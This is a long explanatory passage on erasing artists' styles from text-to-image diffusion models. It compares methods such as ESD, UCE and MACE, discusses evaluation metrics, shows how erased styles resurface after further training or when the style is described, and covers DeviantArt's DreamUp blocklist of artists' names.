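P(x) is the original model's probability of producing picture x, and P(name | x) is the probability it assigns to the name belonging with that picture. The number η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. If η is 1 and Orla Vennick's name is three times as probable for one harbour picture as for another, erasure reduces the first picture's probability, relative to the second's, to a third of what it was.

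A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities directly. But its noise estimates indicate how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable, so the researchers could turn the rule into a target for those estimates:

new e(x, name) = e(x) − η[e(x, name) − e(x)]

Here x is a partly denoised picture. On the right-hand side, e(x) is the original model's noise estimate without a prompt, and e(x, name) is its estimate when the prompt is the artist's name. The difference in brackets is how the name changes the estimate.

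An estimate consists of thousands of numbers. If one of them has e(x) = 0.2 and e(x, name) = 0.5, and η = 1, its new target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The name now lowers this number by 0.3 instead of raising it by 0.3. Image generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt, often by a factor of 7.5, so the number they use would go from 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45 to 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05. The edited model therefore steers away from whatever the name used to mean, rather than just ignoring the name.

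The training uses two copies of the model. The copy being edited starts making a picture from the artist's name and stops partway. The other copy, whose weights stay fixed, estimates the noise in that picture with and without the name, and the software calculates the target from these two estimates. It then adjusts the edited copy's weights to bring that copy's noise estimate closer to the target. The software repeats these steps 1,000 times.

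The developer needs only the artist's name, so Vennick wouldn't have to upload her pictures, which OpenAI's form required. But the method can only subtract what the model connects with the name. If most captions of her work left out her name, the method would have little to subtract, even if the model had learned her style from those pictures.

The result also depends on which weights the developer changes. Cross-attention layers bring the text of the prompt into the image network. When Gandikota and colleagues changed only those layers, Van Gogh's style disappeared from pictures whose prompts named him, with little effect on other artists. When they changed the other layers, they also removed some of his characteristics from other artists' styles. They recommend the first version, ESD-x, for artists, and the second, ESD-u, for nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention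 it. The version recommended for artists therefore protects Vennick mainly against people who type her name.

Researchers tested the erasure method ESD-x on the styles of Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen people looked at five real works and a sixth picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the sixth was by the same artist. Real works scored 3.85 on average and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, slightly more than the 3.16 for works by other human artists with similar styles. After erasure, the model's images scored 1.12. Images made with two methods that only steered the model during generation scored 2.00 and 2.22.

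That is a large effect for such a small study, but the prompts were phrases like "Art by" followed by the artist's name, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone describes the style instead of naming the artist. The researchers also wrote that users couldn't circumvent the erasure even if they had the model's weights, which later tests contradict.

Raising η removes more of the targeted content but does more damage to the model's other pictures. In a test, η = 1 removed 83 percent of nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy in recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures by 7 percent. With η = 10, the figures were 92 and 34 percent.

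### Changing the weights in one calculation

A thousand rounds of training take little computation compared with building a new model, but they add up if hundreds of artists ask to have their styles removed. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces the training with a single calculation. The method, UCE, takes less than a minute.

It edits the same cross-attention layers. The text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, c, which a matrix W in the layer turns into another list, Wc. Each layer has two such matrices. The output of one helps determine where in the picture the word applies, and the output of the other determines what the word adds there.

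To erase an artist, UCE looks for a new matrix that treats the artist's name as if it were a harmless word, such as "art", and treats a list of other names as before. It minimises

Σᵢ |Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*|² + Σⱼ |Wpⱼ − W₀pⱼ|²

W₀ is the original matrix, cᵢ is a name to erase, cᵢ* is the word that replaces it, and pⱼ is a name to preserve. The first sum measures how far the erased names still are from their replacements, and the second how much the preserved names have changed. The solution is

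W = (Σᵢ W₀cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that cᵢcᵢᵀ is a square table. Researchers call this a closed-form solution because it gives the answer directly, without trial and error. The calculation is fast because it needs only the names and the old matrix. The computer doesn't have to make any pictures, and the hardest step is to invert one table, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 rows and 768 columns.

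A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that each word were a single number and that W₀ = 1. The erased name is 2, "art" is 0.5, and the name of another painter, which the developer wants to preserve, is 1. The formula gives

W = (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1) ÷ (2² + 1²) = 0.4

The erased name's output falls from 2 to 0.8, which is still above the 0.5 for "art". The other painter's falls from 1 to 0.4, although it should have stayed the same. Using 768 numbers per word leaves far more room to keep names apart, but similar names still interfere with each other. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a line of best fit, which has the smallest total error but may miss every individual point. The paper proves that a preserved name that overlaps with an erased one must change by at least a certain fraction of the erased name's change,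 which is half in this example.

Their own method allows only changes that have no effect at all on the preserved names. This guarantee is stronger, but protecting more names leaves fewer possible changes. Each word is represented by 768 numbers, so a developer who protected 768 sufficiently different names could not erase anything.

The guarantee also covers only names on the list. In UCE's standard set-up for artists, the list contains 1,733 names that ChatGPT supplied, according to *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024). Well-known painters are likely to be on such a list, but an obscure ink painter who works somewhat like Vennick probably isn't, and so would have less protection if Vennick asked for an erasure.

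### What CLIP score and FID measure

Most of these studies use two automatic scores. One is the CLIP score, for which software encodes a picture and a text with CLIP and compares the two lists of numbers by their angle, as CSD does. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, and on that scale Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores about 31 on everyday captions. When they test whether an artist's style has been erased, the text contains the artist's name, and a lower score counts as success.

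Suppose that "a harbour in the style of Orla Vennick" has a CLIP score of 30 before an edit and 22 afterwards. The edit may have removed her style, but it may instead have removed the harbour or turned the picture into grey noise. If her name hardly appeared in CLIP's training data, the score mostly reflects the harbour, and an edit could leave her style intact without anyone noticing. *TRCE* (2025) used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to judge artistic style because style is subjective. This avoids a fixed formula, but it still requires GPT-4o to have learned the artist's style.

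FID compares two whole collections of pictures. A vision network describes each picture with a list of numbers, and the software calculates

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Each μ is the average of one collection's lists, and each Σ is a table of how the numbers in those lists vary together. Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. The first part of the formula grows when the typical picture changes, and the second grows when the variety of pictures changes. These studies usually use FID to measure damage.

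Researchers often calculate it for pictures made from the captions of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so a model could lose the ability to imitate any ink painter and still score well. Some studies compare the pictures with real photographs and others compare them with the unedited model's pictures, so values from different studies may not be comparable.

### Erasing 100 artists at once

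UCE's developers tested how many of 1,000 artists they could erase together while preserving the rest. With 100 erased, FID on everyday captions was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49. With 500 erased, FID rose to 72.40 and the CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 21.06, so the model no longer followed ordinary prompts properly. The same study cites an estimate that diffusion models can imitate more than 1,800 artists.

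*Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that also checks the effect on artists whose styles should remain. The test covers 200 artists, 100 to erase and 100 to keep, with prompts of the form "Image in the style of" followed by the artist's name. Most of the paper's figures for other methods come from the study that introduced one of them, MACE, which combines a closed-form edit with LoRAs. All the figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

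| Method | CLIP score, erased artists | CLIP score, kept artists | FID, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.63 | 28.90 | 14.04 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 15.19 |
| UCE | 21.35 | 26.32 | 77.72 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 12.71 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.75 | 28.84 | 14.04 |

ESD-x damaged the styles of artists it was supposed to keep almost as much as those it was supposed to erase. Its FID hardly changed, which shows that FID is a poor measure of damage to artistic styles. MACE's FID was lower, and therefore better, than the unedited model's, so a low FID doesn't mean that an edit left the model otherwise unchanged.

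UCE's FID of 77.72 is hard to reconcile with the 15.09 its developers reported, also for 100 erased artists. Their test used a longer list of preserved names, which may explain some of the difference. Anyone who wanted to use UCE would need to repeat the test before relying on the developers' figure.

Semantic Surgery did best overall, but it doesn't change the model. It changes the prompt after the text encoder has turned it into numbers:

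e′ = e − ρ(e_name − e_empty)

Here e is the encoded prompt, e_name is the encoded name and e_empty is the encoded empty prompt. The software estimates ρ, a number between 0 and 1, from how closely the prompt resembles the name. If the resemblance is too weak, the software leaves the prompt unchanged, so the method's FID on everyday captions is exactly the same as the unedited model's. This could work well on a hosted service, but users of an open-weight model could remove the step, just as they can remove a filter.

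*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the model's weights. It erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 4.3 seconds. Celebrity-recognition software identified them in 99.17 percent of pictures before the edit and 3.44 percent afterwards. For 100 other celebrities, the figure fell only from 97.51 to 94.42 percent. UCE took 2.1 seconds, but the software still recognised the erased celebrities in 58.67 percent of pictures. MACE reduced that figure to 8.02 percent but took half an hour.

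UCE can change a matrix W in any way, while Sun and colleagues' method only rotates its columns. It replaces W with PW, where P is a matrix that turns every column in the same way and leaves the columns' lengths and the angles between them unchanged. They chose this after a small experiment with the prompt "cat". Halving all the numbers in the matrices made almost no difference to the picture, whereas a small rotation changed what it showed. When they rotated each column separately, the picture quality collapsed, so the angles between columns seem to matter for the model as a whole.

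The result for celebrities doesn't necessarily carry over to artists. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* offers a reason, based on an experiment that copied each of the 16 cross-attention layers separately from an edited model into the original to measure its contribution to the erasure. On average, the most important layer accounted for 72 percent of the effect for celebrities, 26 percent for objects and 21 percent for artists' styles. Removing a style therefore requires changing more of the model, which creates more opportunities to damage something else.

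Sun and colleagues report weaker results for painters than for faces. After they erased Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet separately, the CLIP scores were 21.08, 20.92 and 21.35. ESD, which is three years older, did better on Van Gogh and Monet, with lower scores of 20.10 and 19.73, but the newer method caused less change to pictures generated from everyday captions.

### Damage to other painters

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) also targets Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, and measures how erasing their styles affects those of other painters. Its method, CARE, works inside the cross-attention layers while the model generates an image. An earlier method of this kind subtracted everything the model associated with an artist's name, which for Van Gogh includes features that other painters share, such as visible brushstrokes. CARE compares his name with a few other names,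 six by default, and mostly subtracts what is particular to him.

Upman and colleagues erased one painter at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and calculated FID for the other two, Andy Warhol and Caravaggio. The figures for MACE come from an earlier study that used the same test.

| Erased painter | CLIP score before | After CARE | After MACE | FID of the four others, CARE | FID of the four others, MACE |
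|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 29.21 | 23.63 | 27.74 | 2.4–8.6 | 65.8–83.4 |
| Picasso | 29.06 | 26.99 | 27.11 | 1.7–7.5 | 49.9–76.1 |
| Monet | 29.02 | 24.58 | 26.89 | 4.2–7.2 | 69.4–88.4 |

MACE changed the other painters' pictures far more than CARE did and still removed less of the target. But CARE lowered Picasso's CLIP score by only about two points, so the other painters' styles may have been preserved partly because the method didn't do very much. A setting in CARE controls the balance between removal and preservation. When Upman and colleagues turned it too far towards preservation in a test on the actor Bruce Lee, the other faces were preserved but his came back almost completely.

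The scores for MACE also show why CLIP scores should not be compared between studies. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Van Gogh erased by MACE, Upman and colleagues report a score of 27.74, while Sun and colleagues report 23.49. This difference is larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods.

Erasing one painter's style can damage others, and it is hard to predict which. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* reports tests on 24 other concepts for each one erased, ranging from closely related to unrelated. When an object was erased, the eight closest concepts accounted for 39 percent of the damage and the eight most distant for 29 percent. For a style, the shares were 35 and 33 percent. The difference between styles and objects is modest, but it suggests that preserving a few similar painters won't be enough.

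CAPE, the solution proposed there, also leaves the weights alone and weakens the style during generation. On seven artists' styles, it produced the largest change according to two measures, one of them based on the Gram matrix. However, MACE removed the most style by CLIP score, and ESD-x removed the most by CSD. A developer could choose any of the three and cite a measure on which it came first. Lokesh and colleagues found that the Gram matrix is a particularly poor guide.

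### Newer models and living artists

Most of this evidence concerns a model from August 2022 and painters who died long ago. Van Gogh is a convenient target because his work is easy to recognize, both for people and for CLIP. He is a poor proxy for Vennick, who has far fewer pictures in the training data.

The original ESD study is still one of the better tests on living artists. Of the artists it tested, McKernan, Edlin and Eng are alive, though Kinkade died in 2012. CAPE's examples include Adrian Ghenie, a living Romanian painter. The 200-artist test covers far more names but reports only averages, so an individual artist can't tell from it whether erasure would work for her.

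Several studies cover newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on FLUX and versions of Stable Diffusion, and Sun and colleagues show examples from FLUX.1, including Van Gogh's style. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative numbers. It covers Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and two sizes of Infinity, which builds pictures piece by piece instead of removing noise. The study targeted ten styles, mostly general ones such as Cubism and watercolour, plus Van Gogh.

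Kumar and colleagues first had to replace the software usually used to check whether a style has been erased. UnlearnCanvas, a standard benchmark, includes style-recognition software trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. On unedited pictures from the newer models, it identified the requested style at most 6 percent of the time. A developer who relied on it could have reported a 94 percent success rate without erasing anything. The researchers instead used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. It recognised the style in 84 of the 89 pictures in which two people had both seen it.

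BLOCK, a method for erasing styles, replaces the layer that passes the encoded prompt to the image network. The new layer breaks each word into features, only 32 of which are active at once. To erase a style, it makes the features that belong to that style behave as if the prompt were empty. Preparing the layer takes about 100 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5, after which each erasure takes less than a second.

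Kumar and colleagues count an erasure as successful when LLaVA doesn't find the requested style. But LLaVA often failed to find the style in pictures from the unedited models too. The first column below shows the percentage of those pictures in which LLaVA did find it, calculated as 100 minus their figure for how often it failed.

| Model | Style not found, unedited | After UCE | After BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
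| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9% | 61.8% | 69.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 68.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% |
| Infinity, smaller | 61.2% | 68.6% | 86.8% |
| Infinity, larger | 36.8% | 76.8% | 85.4% |

UCE's 67 percent success rate on FLUX.1 is no better than doing nothing. BLOCK clearly helped on all four models, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the style remained in three pictures out of ten. When Kumar and colleagues prepared BLOCK's layer with only five of the ten styles, it removed those five in 71 percent of pictures and the other five in 53 percent. Vennick's style would almost certainly be one that the layer had not been prepared with.

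Su and colleagues found that artists' names already have little effect in some newer models, so erasing a name from those models may not change much. Users can still get some styles by describing them or uploading a picture, which is a bigger problem that most of these tests don't measure.

It is unclear whether any company has used concept erasure to answer an artist's request. The studies describe experiments, not services available to artists, and Stability AI's public commitments were about training data. An artist couldn't find out by typing her name into a hosted service, just as Rutkowski couldn't learn that way what had changed in version 2.0.

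## Tests of whether an erased style stays erased

Suppose a developer erases Orla Vennick's style, and typing her name now produces an ordinary harbour. The model may have lost the ability to draw harbours in her brown ink and green wash, or it may still have the ability but no longer connect it with her name. Most erasure scores come from tests that only prompt with the artist's name, which can't distinguish between these two cases. If the model still has the ability, someone could bring the style back by describing it in other words or training the model further.

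### Hidden or removed

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first outcome destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. To tell the two apart, they used seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase ten objects, such as golf balls and churches, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

The tests covered ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and RECE. RECE repeats a closed-form edit several times. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to get better at it, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

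In one test, the unedited model started a picture of the erased concept and the edited model finished it. The test is a way to examine a model but not much of a loophole, since anyone who can run it already has the unedited model. The table shows how often software recognised the object in the finished pictures. When the unedited model drew the whole picture, the software recognised the object 78 percent of the time.

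| Method | Name typed | Unedited model draws 5 of 50 steps | Unedited model draws 10 of 50 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

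All seven methods appear to work when the tester types the erased name. But when the unedited model ran the first ten steps, the UCE model could still finish most of the pictures, so it had evidently kept much of what it needed to draw the objects. The early steps explain part of this result because they settle much of the layout. They can't explain all of it, because the lowest-scoring models started from the same point and rarely finished the object. However, those models were also worse at drawing things nobody had erased, so they may have scored low partly because they had become worse at drawing in general.

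Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew instead of the erased concept. As the erasure got stronger, models erased with gradient ascent and task vectors tended to draw one similar substitute, while those erased with either version of ESD drew a variety of pictures. This fits the distinction, because a model that is still guided toward the concept but can't draw it should draw the nearest thing it can, whereas a model that is no longer guided toward it could draw anything. They acknowledge that this test is sometimes misleading.

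The recognition software covered only objects, so the evidence on styles consists of CLIP scores, which were averaged with those for objects, and some examples. After UCE had erased Van Gogh's style, the edited model returned to it when the unedited model had drawn only five steps of the image. The task-vector model filled in the missing middle of *The Starry Night* recognisably. This is limited evidence that the style survived, because the model could copy from the rest of the painting, and a model that had never trained on Van Gogh might also have continued the swirls. Earlier studies had shown that people who search for the right input can often recover erased concepts, including styles.

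Another approach is to look inside the model, as *An Illusion of Unlearning?* did for models that sort data into categories. It found that many erasure methods seemed to work mainly because the model's last layer no longer matched the features from earlier layers. Image generators work differently, but the finding is another reason to distrust tests that check only the output.

It isn't clear what complete removal of a style would mean. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase the related style of Edvard Munch. A model that can still imitate Munch has kept much of what it needs to imitate Van Gogh, so removing one painter's style completely would probably damage related ones.

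### When further training brings a concept back

Developers and users often train a finished model further to improve it or teach it something new. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can restore erased content even when nobody is trying to, an effect they call concept resurgence.

In one experiment, researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and then trained the model on pictures of other things, such as trout, bees and roses. They compared ESD, UCE and MACE with four methods that retrain some or all of the weights. The table shows how often software recognised the erased celebrity or object.

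| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Five of the seven methods lost most of their effect on celebrities. The film character Iron Man returned less often. He appeared in none of the pictures with UCE and in 10 to 37 percent with each of the other methods. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the figure for celebrities rose from 29 to 93 percent with ESD but stayed below 1 percent with UCE.

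Further training can undo an erasure because both change the same weights. Let Δ be the list of changes the erasure made and g the list of changes the later training makes. The share of the erasure that the later training reverses is

−(g · Δ) ÷ |Δ|²

Suppose a model has only two weights. If the erasure changed them by −3 and −1, and later training on other people's faces changes them by +2 and −1, the share undone is (6 − 1) ÷ 10, or half. The later training moved the first weight back because that weight also helps to draw other faces. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that in a much simpler, linear model, any overlap between what the erasure removed and what the later training changes is enough to bring back some of the concept. They leave open whether the proof extends to real generators.

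UCE resisted further training best, but it left the most knowledge behind in Lu and colleagues' test. Both results can hold because UCE redirects a name, and training on pictures captioned with other names is unlikely to change what the erased name means. An erasure can therefore last without removing the model's underlying knowledge.

### Results for styles

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested artists' styles, which Suriyakumar and colleagues did not. They report that erased concepts return even after training on general or unrelated material. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained each edited model on ten new subjects in turn, using 50 pictures of each, after screening out any that showed the erased concept. They then generated 100 pictures and used software to look for the erased concept. With the unedited model, the software found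 Van Gogh's style and golf balls 98 percent of the time each. The table gives their results before and after the extra training.

| Method | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after | Golf ball, before | Golf ball, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 8% | 44% | 0% | 54% |
| SalUn | 15% | 70% | 0% | 46% |
| EraseDiff | 13% | 60% | – | – |
| UCE | 31% | 53% | 1% | 11% |
| SPM | 73% | 75% | 29% | 53% |
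| CA | 96% | 94% | 63% | 96% |
| MACE | – | – | 0% | 15% |
| Receler | 0% | 13% | 0% | 4% |

CA and SPM had hardly erased Van Gogh's style. With three of the four methods that had reduced it to below 20 percent, it returned to between 44 and 70 percent. Picasso's style also returned, rising from 19 to 53 percent with EraseDiff and from 23 to 56 percent with SalUn.

Two features of the experiment probably make the results for Van Gogh look worse. The extra pictures, which were supposed to be unrelated to him, showed Impressionism, Fauvism, Expressionism and other art movements. A model might learn to paint somewhat like Van Gogh from those, even if none of his own style was left in the weights. Giving the same training to a model that had never seen his work would have shown how much this matters. The second feature is that 14 of the 20 test prompts mentioned stars, swirls or spirals as well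 as his name, so a model that ignored the name could still have produced an image that the software classified as a Van Gogh.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used a similar ten-stage training sequence and the same two concepts, Van Gogh's style and the golf ball. After erasure with ESD-u, the style returned five stages later than the golf ball. After erasure with ESD-x, only the golf ball returned. They suggest that a style depends on many parts of the network, so later training has to change more of them to restore it. This fits the evidence that erasing a style involves more layers than erasing a celebrity. But they tested only one style and one object, and George and colleagues' figures don't show a consistent difference between the two.

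The studies' results also differ on whether the erasure worked at all. After golf balls were erased with UCE, and before any further training, George and colleagues still found them in 1 percent of pictures, while Aladawi and colleagues found them in 80 percent, probably because the settings differed. For Van Gogh's style, the figures were 31 and 11 percent. A developer therefore has to test the particular model it has edited.

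### Naming a style and describing it

Benchmarks cover more styles than these experiments do. New methods still report results on UnlearnCanvas. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), for instance, reports good erasure on 50 of the benchmark's styles and 20 of its objects without damage to the rest of the model. But Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, list UnlearnCanvas among the benchmarks that test erasure only with prompts that name the concept, so a method that merely hides a style can do well on it.

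EraseBench, from 2025, includes 15 art styles and also tests synonyms and related concepts. According to *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, the benchmark's main finding is that erasure can also suppress things related to the target in meaning or appearance. Wei and colleagues consider EraseBench's synonyms too short to be a hard test of whether the concept is gone.

Their own benchmark, EMMA, has 206 concepts, 40 of them art styles. ChatGPT wrote descriptions of each style that leave out its name. The Van Gogh description mentions starry nights, sunflowers, cypress trees and thick paint. Wei and colleagues then checked the pictures with software trained on 129 styles. They report how often the software failed to find the erased style, so the second and third columns below are 100 minus their figures. The last two columns show how often the model could still produce other styles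 when asked. All the results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Erased style, named | Erased style, briefly described | Other styles, random | Other styles, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 67.8% | 18.6% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| CA | 13.6% | 13.5% | 39.5% | 27.7% |
| ESD | 1.7% | 6.5% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| UCE | 4.7% | 8.4% | 39.7% | 30.2% |
| MACE | 3.6% | 11.6% | 62.4% | 58.1% |

MACE prevented 95 percent of the successes for prompts with the name but only 38 percent of those for prompts with a description. For ESD, the figures were 97 and 65 percent. The two shares should be about equal if erasure removes the style itself, so these methods mostly broke the style's connection with the name. The software presumably sometimes detects a style that isn't there, which would make the erasures look less thorough than they were.

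Wei and colleagues conclude that erased concepts often resurface when a prompt describes them. This is true of styles but easy to exaggerate, because even the unedited model produced the right style less than a fifth of the time from a short description and 11 percent of the time from a long one.

The damage to other styles is more worrying. After ESD erased one style, the model could produce a similar one only 20 percent of the time, down from 69 percent. MACE did far less damage but was the least effective of the three stronger methods against descriptions. Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off for objects.

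### How well the defences hold up

The developers of newer methods say theirs are more robust, and some are. After erasure with Receler, Van Gogh's style returned in only 13 percent of George and colleagues' pictures and not at all in Aladawi and colleagues' tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, report that their method resisted five kinds of deliberate attack better, on average, than the methods they compared it with. They also found that erased concepts could be brought back in all eight existing methods they examined. The new method needs the same scrutiny from independent researchers.

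Aladawi and colleagues offer an extra step that strengthens an existing erasure in about six minutes. They tested it on a model from which ESD-u had erased Van Gogh's style. During further training, software recognised the style in up to 71.4 percent of pictures without the step and up to 28.6 percent with it. They call this complete protection because they count a concept as revived only if the figure reaches at least 30 percent. The improvement is big, but an artist would hardly call the protection complete when more than a quarter of the pictures were still recognisable as Van Gogh's at the worst point. For the golf ball, the step only delayed the return. It limits how the developer changes the weights while applying it, but can't limit what someone else does to them later.

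Newer methods aren't always more robust. UCE, a 2023 method, withstood further training better than several later ones. STEREO resisted most of Lu and colleagues' tests, but the trade-off was poor results on other concepts.

There is fairly good evidence that erasure stops casual users, even if determined ones find a way around it. Most people who want an artist's style type the artist's name, and in EMMA the three stronger methods left the named style in fewer than 5 percent of pictures. Describing the style instead usually fails too, at least with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Erasure is therefore useful to an artist whose main complaint is that thousands of people use her name as a prompt.

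With an open-weight model, casual users may download a retrained version or an add-on that one determined person has made. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that after further training, some models drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane. This happened in less than 1 percent of prompts.

A hosted service can prevent much of the trouble described here by keeping users from changing its weights, but its own updates could still undo an erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that developers commonly add to an existing model instead of starting again, and that any such addition might restore what an earlier edit had suppressed. Their evidence comes from academic benchmarks, and they say more research is needed on real deployments. The remedy is simple in principle, but the company would have to repeat the tests after each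 update, and erase the style again if necessary, for every artist on its list.

### What a passed test proves

A test can show conclusively that an edited model is still able to produce Vennick's style, provided that software and people who know her work agree that the style appears in the output. A test in which the style doesn't appear shows only that the model didn't produce it for the prompts used.

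Even for those prompts, the number of pictures matters. Before further training, the software found Van Gogh's style in none of the 100 pictures from George and colleagues' Receler model. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none in n independent pictures would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

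If none of 100 pictures shows the artist's style, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 percent. At that rate, 10,000 requests using his name could produce 300 pictures in his style. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 pictures without a failure. The uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest, because George and colleagues made five pictures from each of 20 prompts, and pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

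Test results can also depend on the choice of artist. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation for using only Van Gogh to represent artistic style. *TEA* (2026) compared his style with that of the living artist Kelly McKernan and found that the erasure method GLoCE gave very different results for the two. Newer kinds of generator also need their own tests. In *Obliviate* (2026), which studies models that build pictures piece by piece, several erasure methods left Van Gogh's swirling skies clearly visible.

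For a little-known artist, the tester also has to check what the model could do before the edit. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) left styles out of its experiments because Stable Diffusion 1.4 didn't produce many of them consistently. If the unedited model never connected Vennick's name with her style, the edited one will pass any test that relies on her name. The tester could still compare the two models using descriptions of her work, although EMMA's results suggest that it would take many pictures to see a difference.

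## Blocking artists' names in prompts: DreamUp and ChatGPT

A company that runs an image generator as a hosted service can refuse prompts that name an artist without changing the model. DeviantArt offered artists this option when it launched its generator, DreamUp, on 9 November 2022, two weeks before Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out. OpenAI later adopted a broader rule for its generators.

### DreamUp's list

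DreamUp was Stable Diffusion with a few additions. DeviantArt chief executive Moti Levy and a colleague told The Verge, whose report cur.at reproduces, that the company wasn't training the model itself. It therefore couldn't remove an artist's work from Stability AI's dataset and retrain. It could only control prompts, and Plagiarism Today's *Lessons from DeviantArt's AI Debacle* (2022) reports that DeviantArt saw this control as the main difference between DreamUp and ordinary Stable Diffusion.

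Artists applied through a form, and staff reviewed each application by hand. If DeviantArt approved an application, it added the artist's name, aliases and named creations to a list of blocked phrases, according to *Creatives Fight Back*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The form, DeviantArt's *DreamUp Username Opt-Out Request*, said the company was currently approving artists "most likely to have been sourced by Stable Diffusion".

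That restriction made some sense. Blocking a name achieves little if the name doesn't affect the model's output, and a very long list would reject harmless prompts, because many artists share a name with a flower, a month or another person. But Orla Vennick might well not have qualified. Have I Been Trained could have shown her that her pictures were in the training data, but not that the model had learned her name.

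Even artists who got onto the list were protected only on DreamUp, because anyone could type the same prompt into another copy of Stable Diffusion. The list was probably most useful for keeping imitations off DeviantArt, where they would have appeared alongside the originals.

Two further rules dealt with pictures that the list missed. Users who posted DreamUp pictures on DeviantArt had to credit the artists whose work had influenced them, and members could report pictures that seemed to imitate someone's style. In unclear cases, DeviantArt would ask the artist to judge, who knows the work best but also has the most at stake. The crediting rule is weaker because it relies on users knowing whose work they have drawn on, and someone who asks for a harbour in brown ink and green wash may never have heard of Vennick.

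The list got little credit at the time because members were furious about the separate opt-out from AI datasets that DeviantArt had launched with DreamUp, which artists had to select one work at a time. DeviantArt changed its terms within hours, according to Artnet News' *DeviantArt’s New A.I. Generator Angers Artists for Promising—But Failing—to Protect Creator’s Rights*, and the "noai" label then became the default. Artnet News also reported that every work on the site had been available for DreamUp to scrape. That is hard to reconcile with DreamUp having been trained before it launched, and DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp* denies that the company ever used members' uploads to train it. But Stability AI's training data did include pictures from DeviantArt, so members had reason to feel that the damage was already done.

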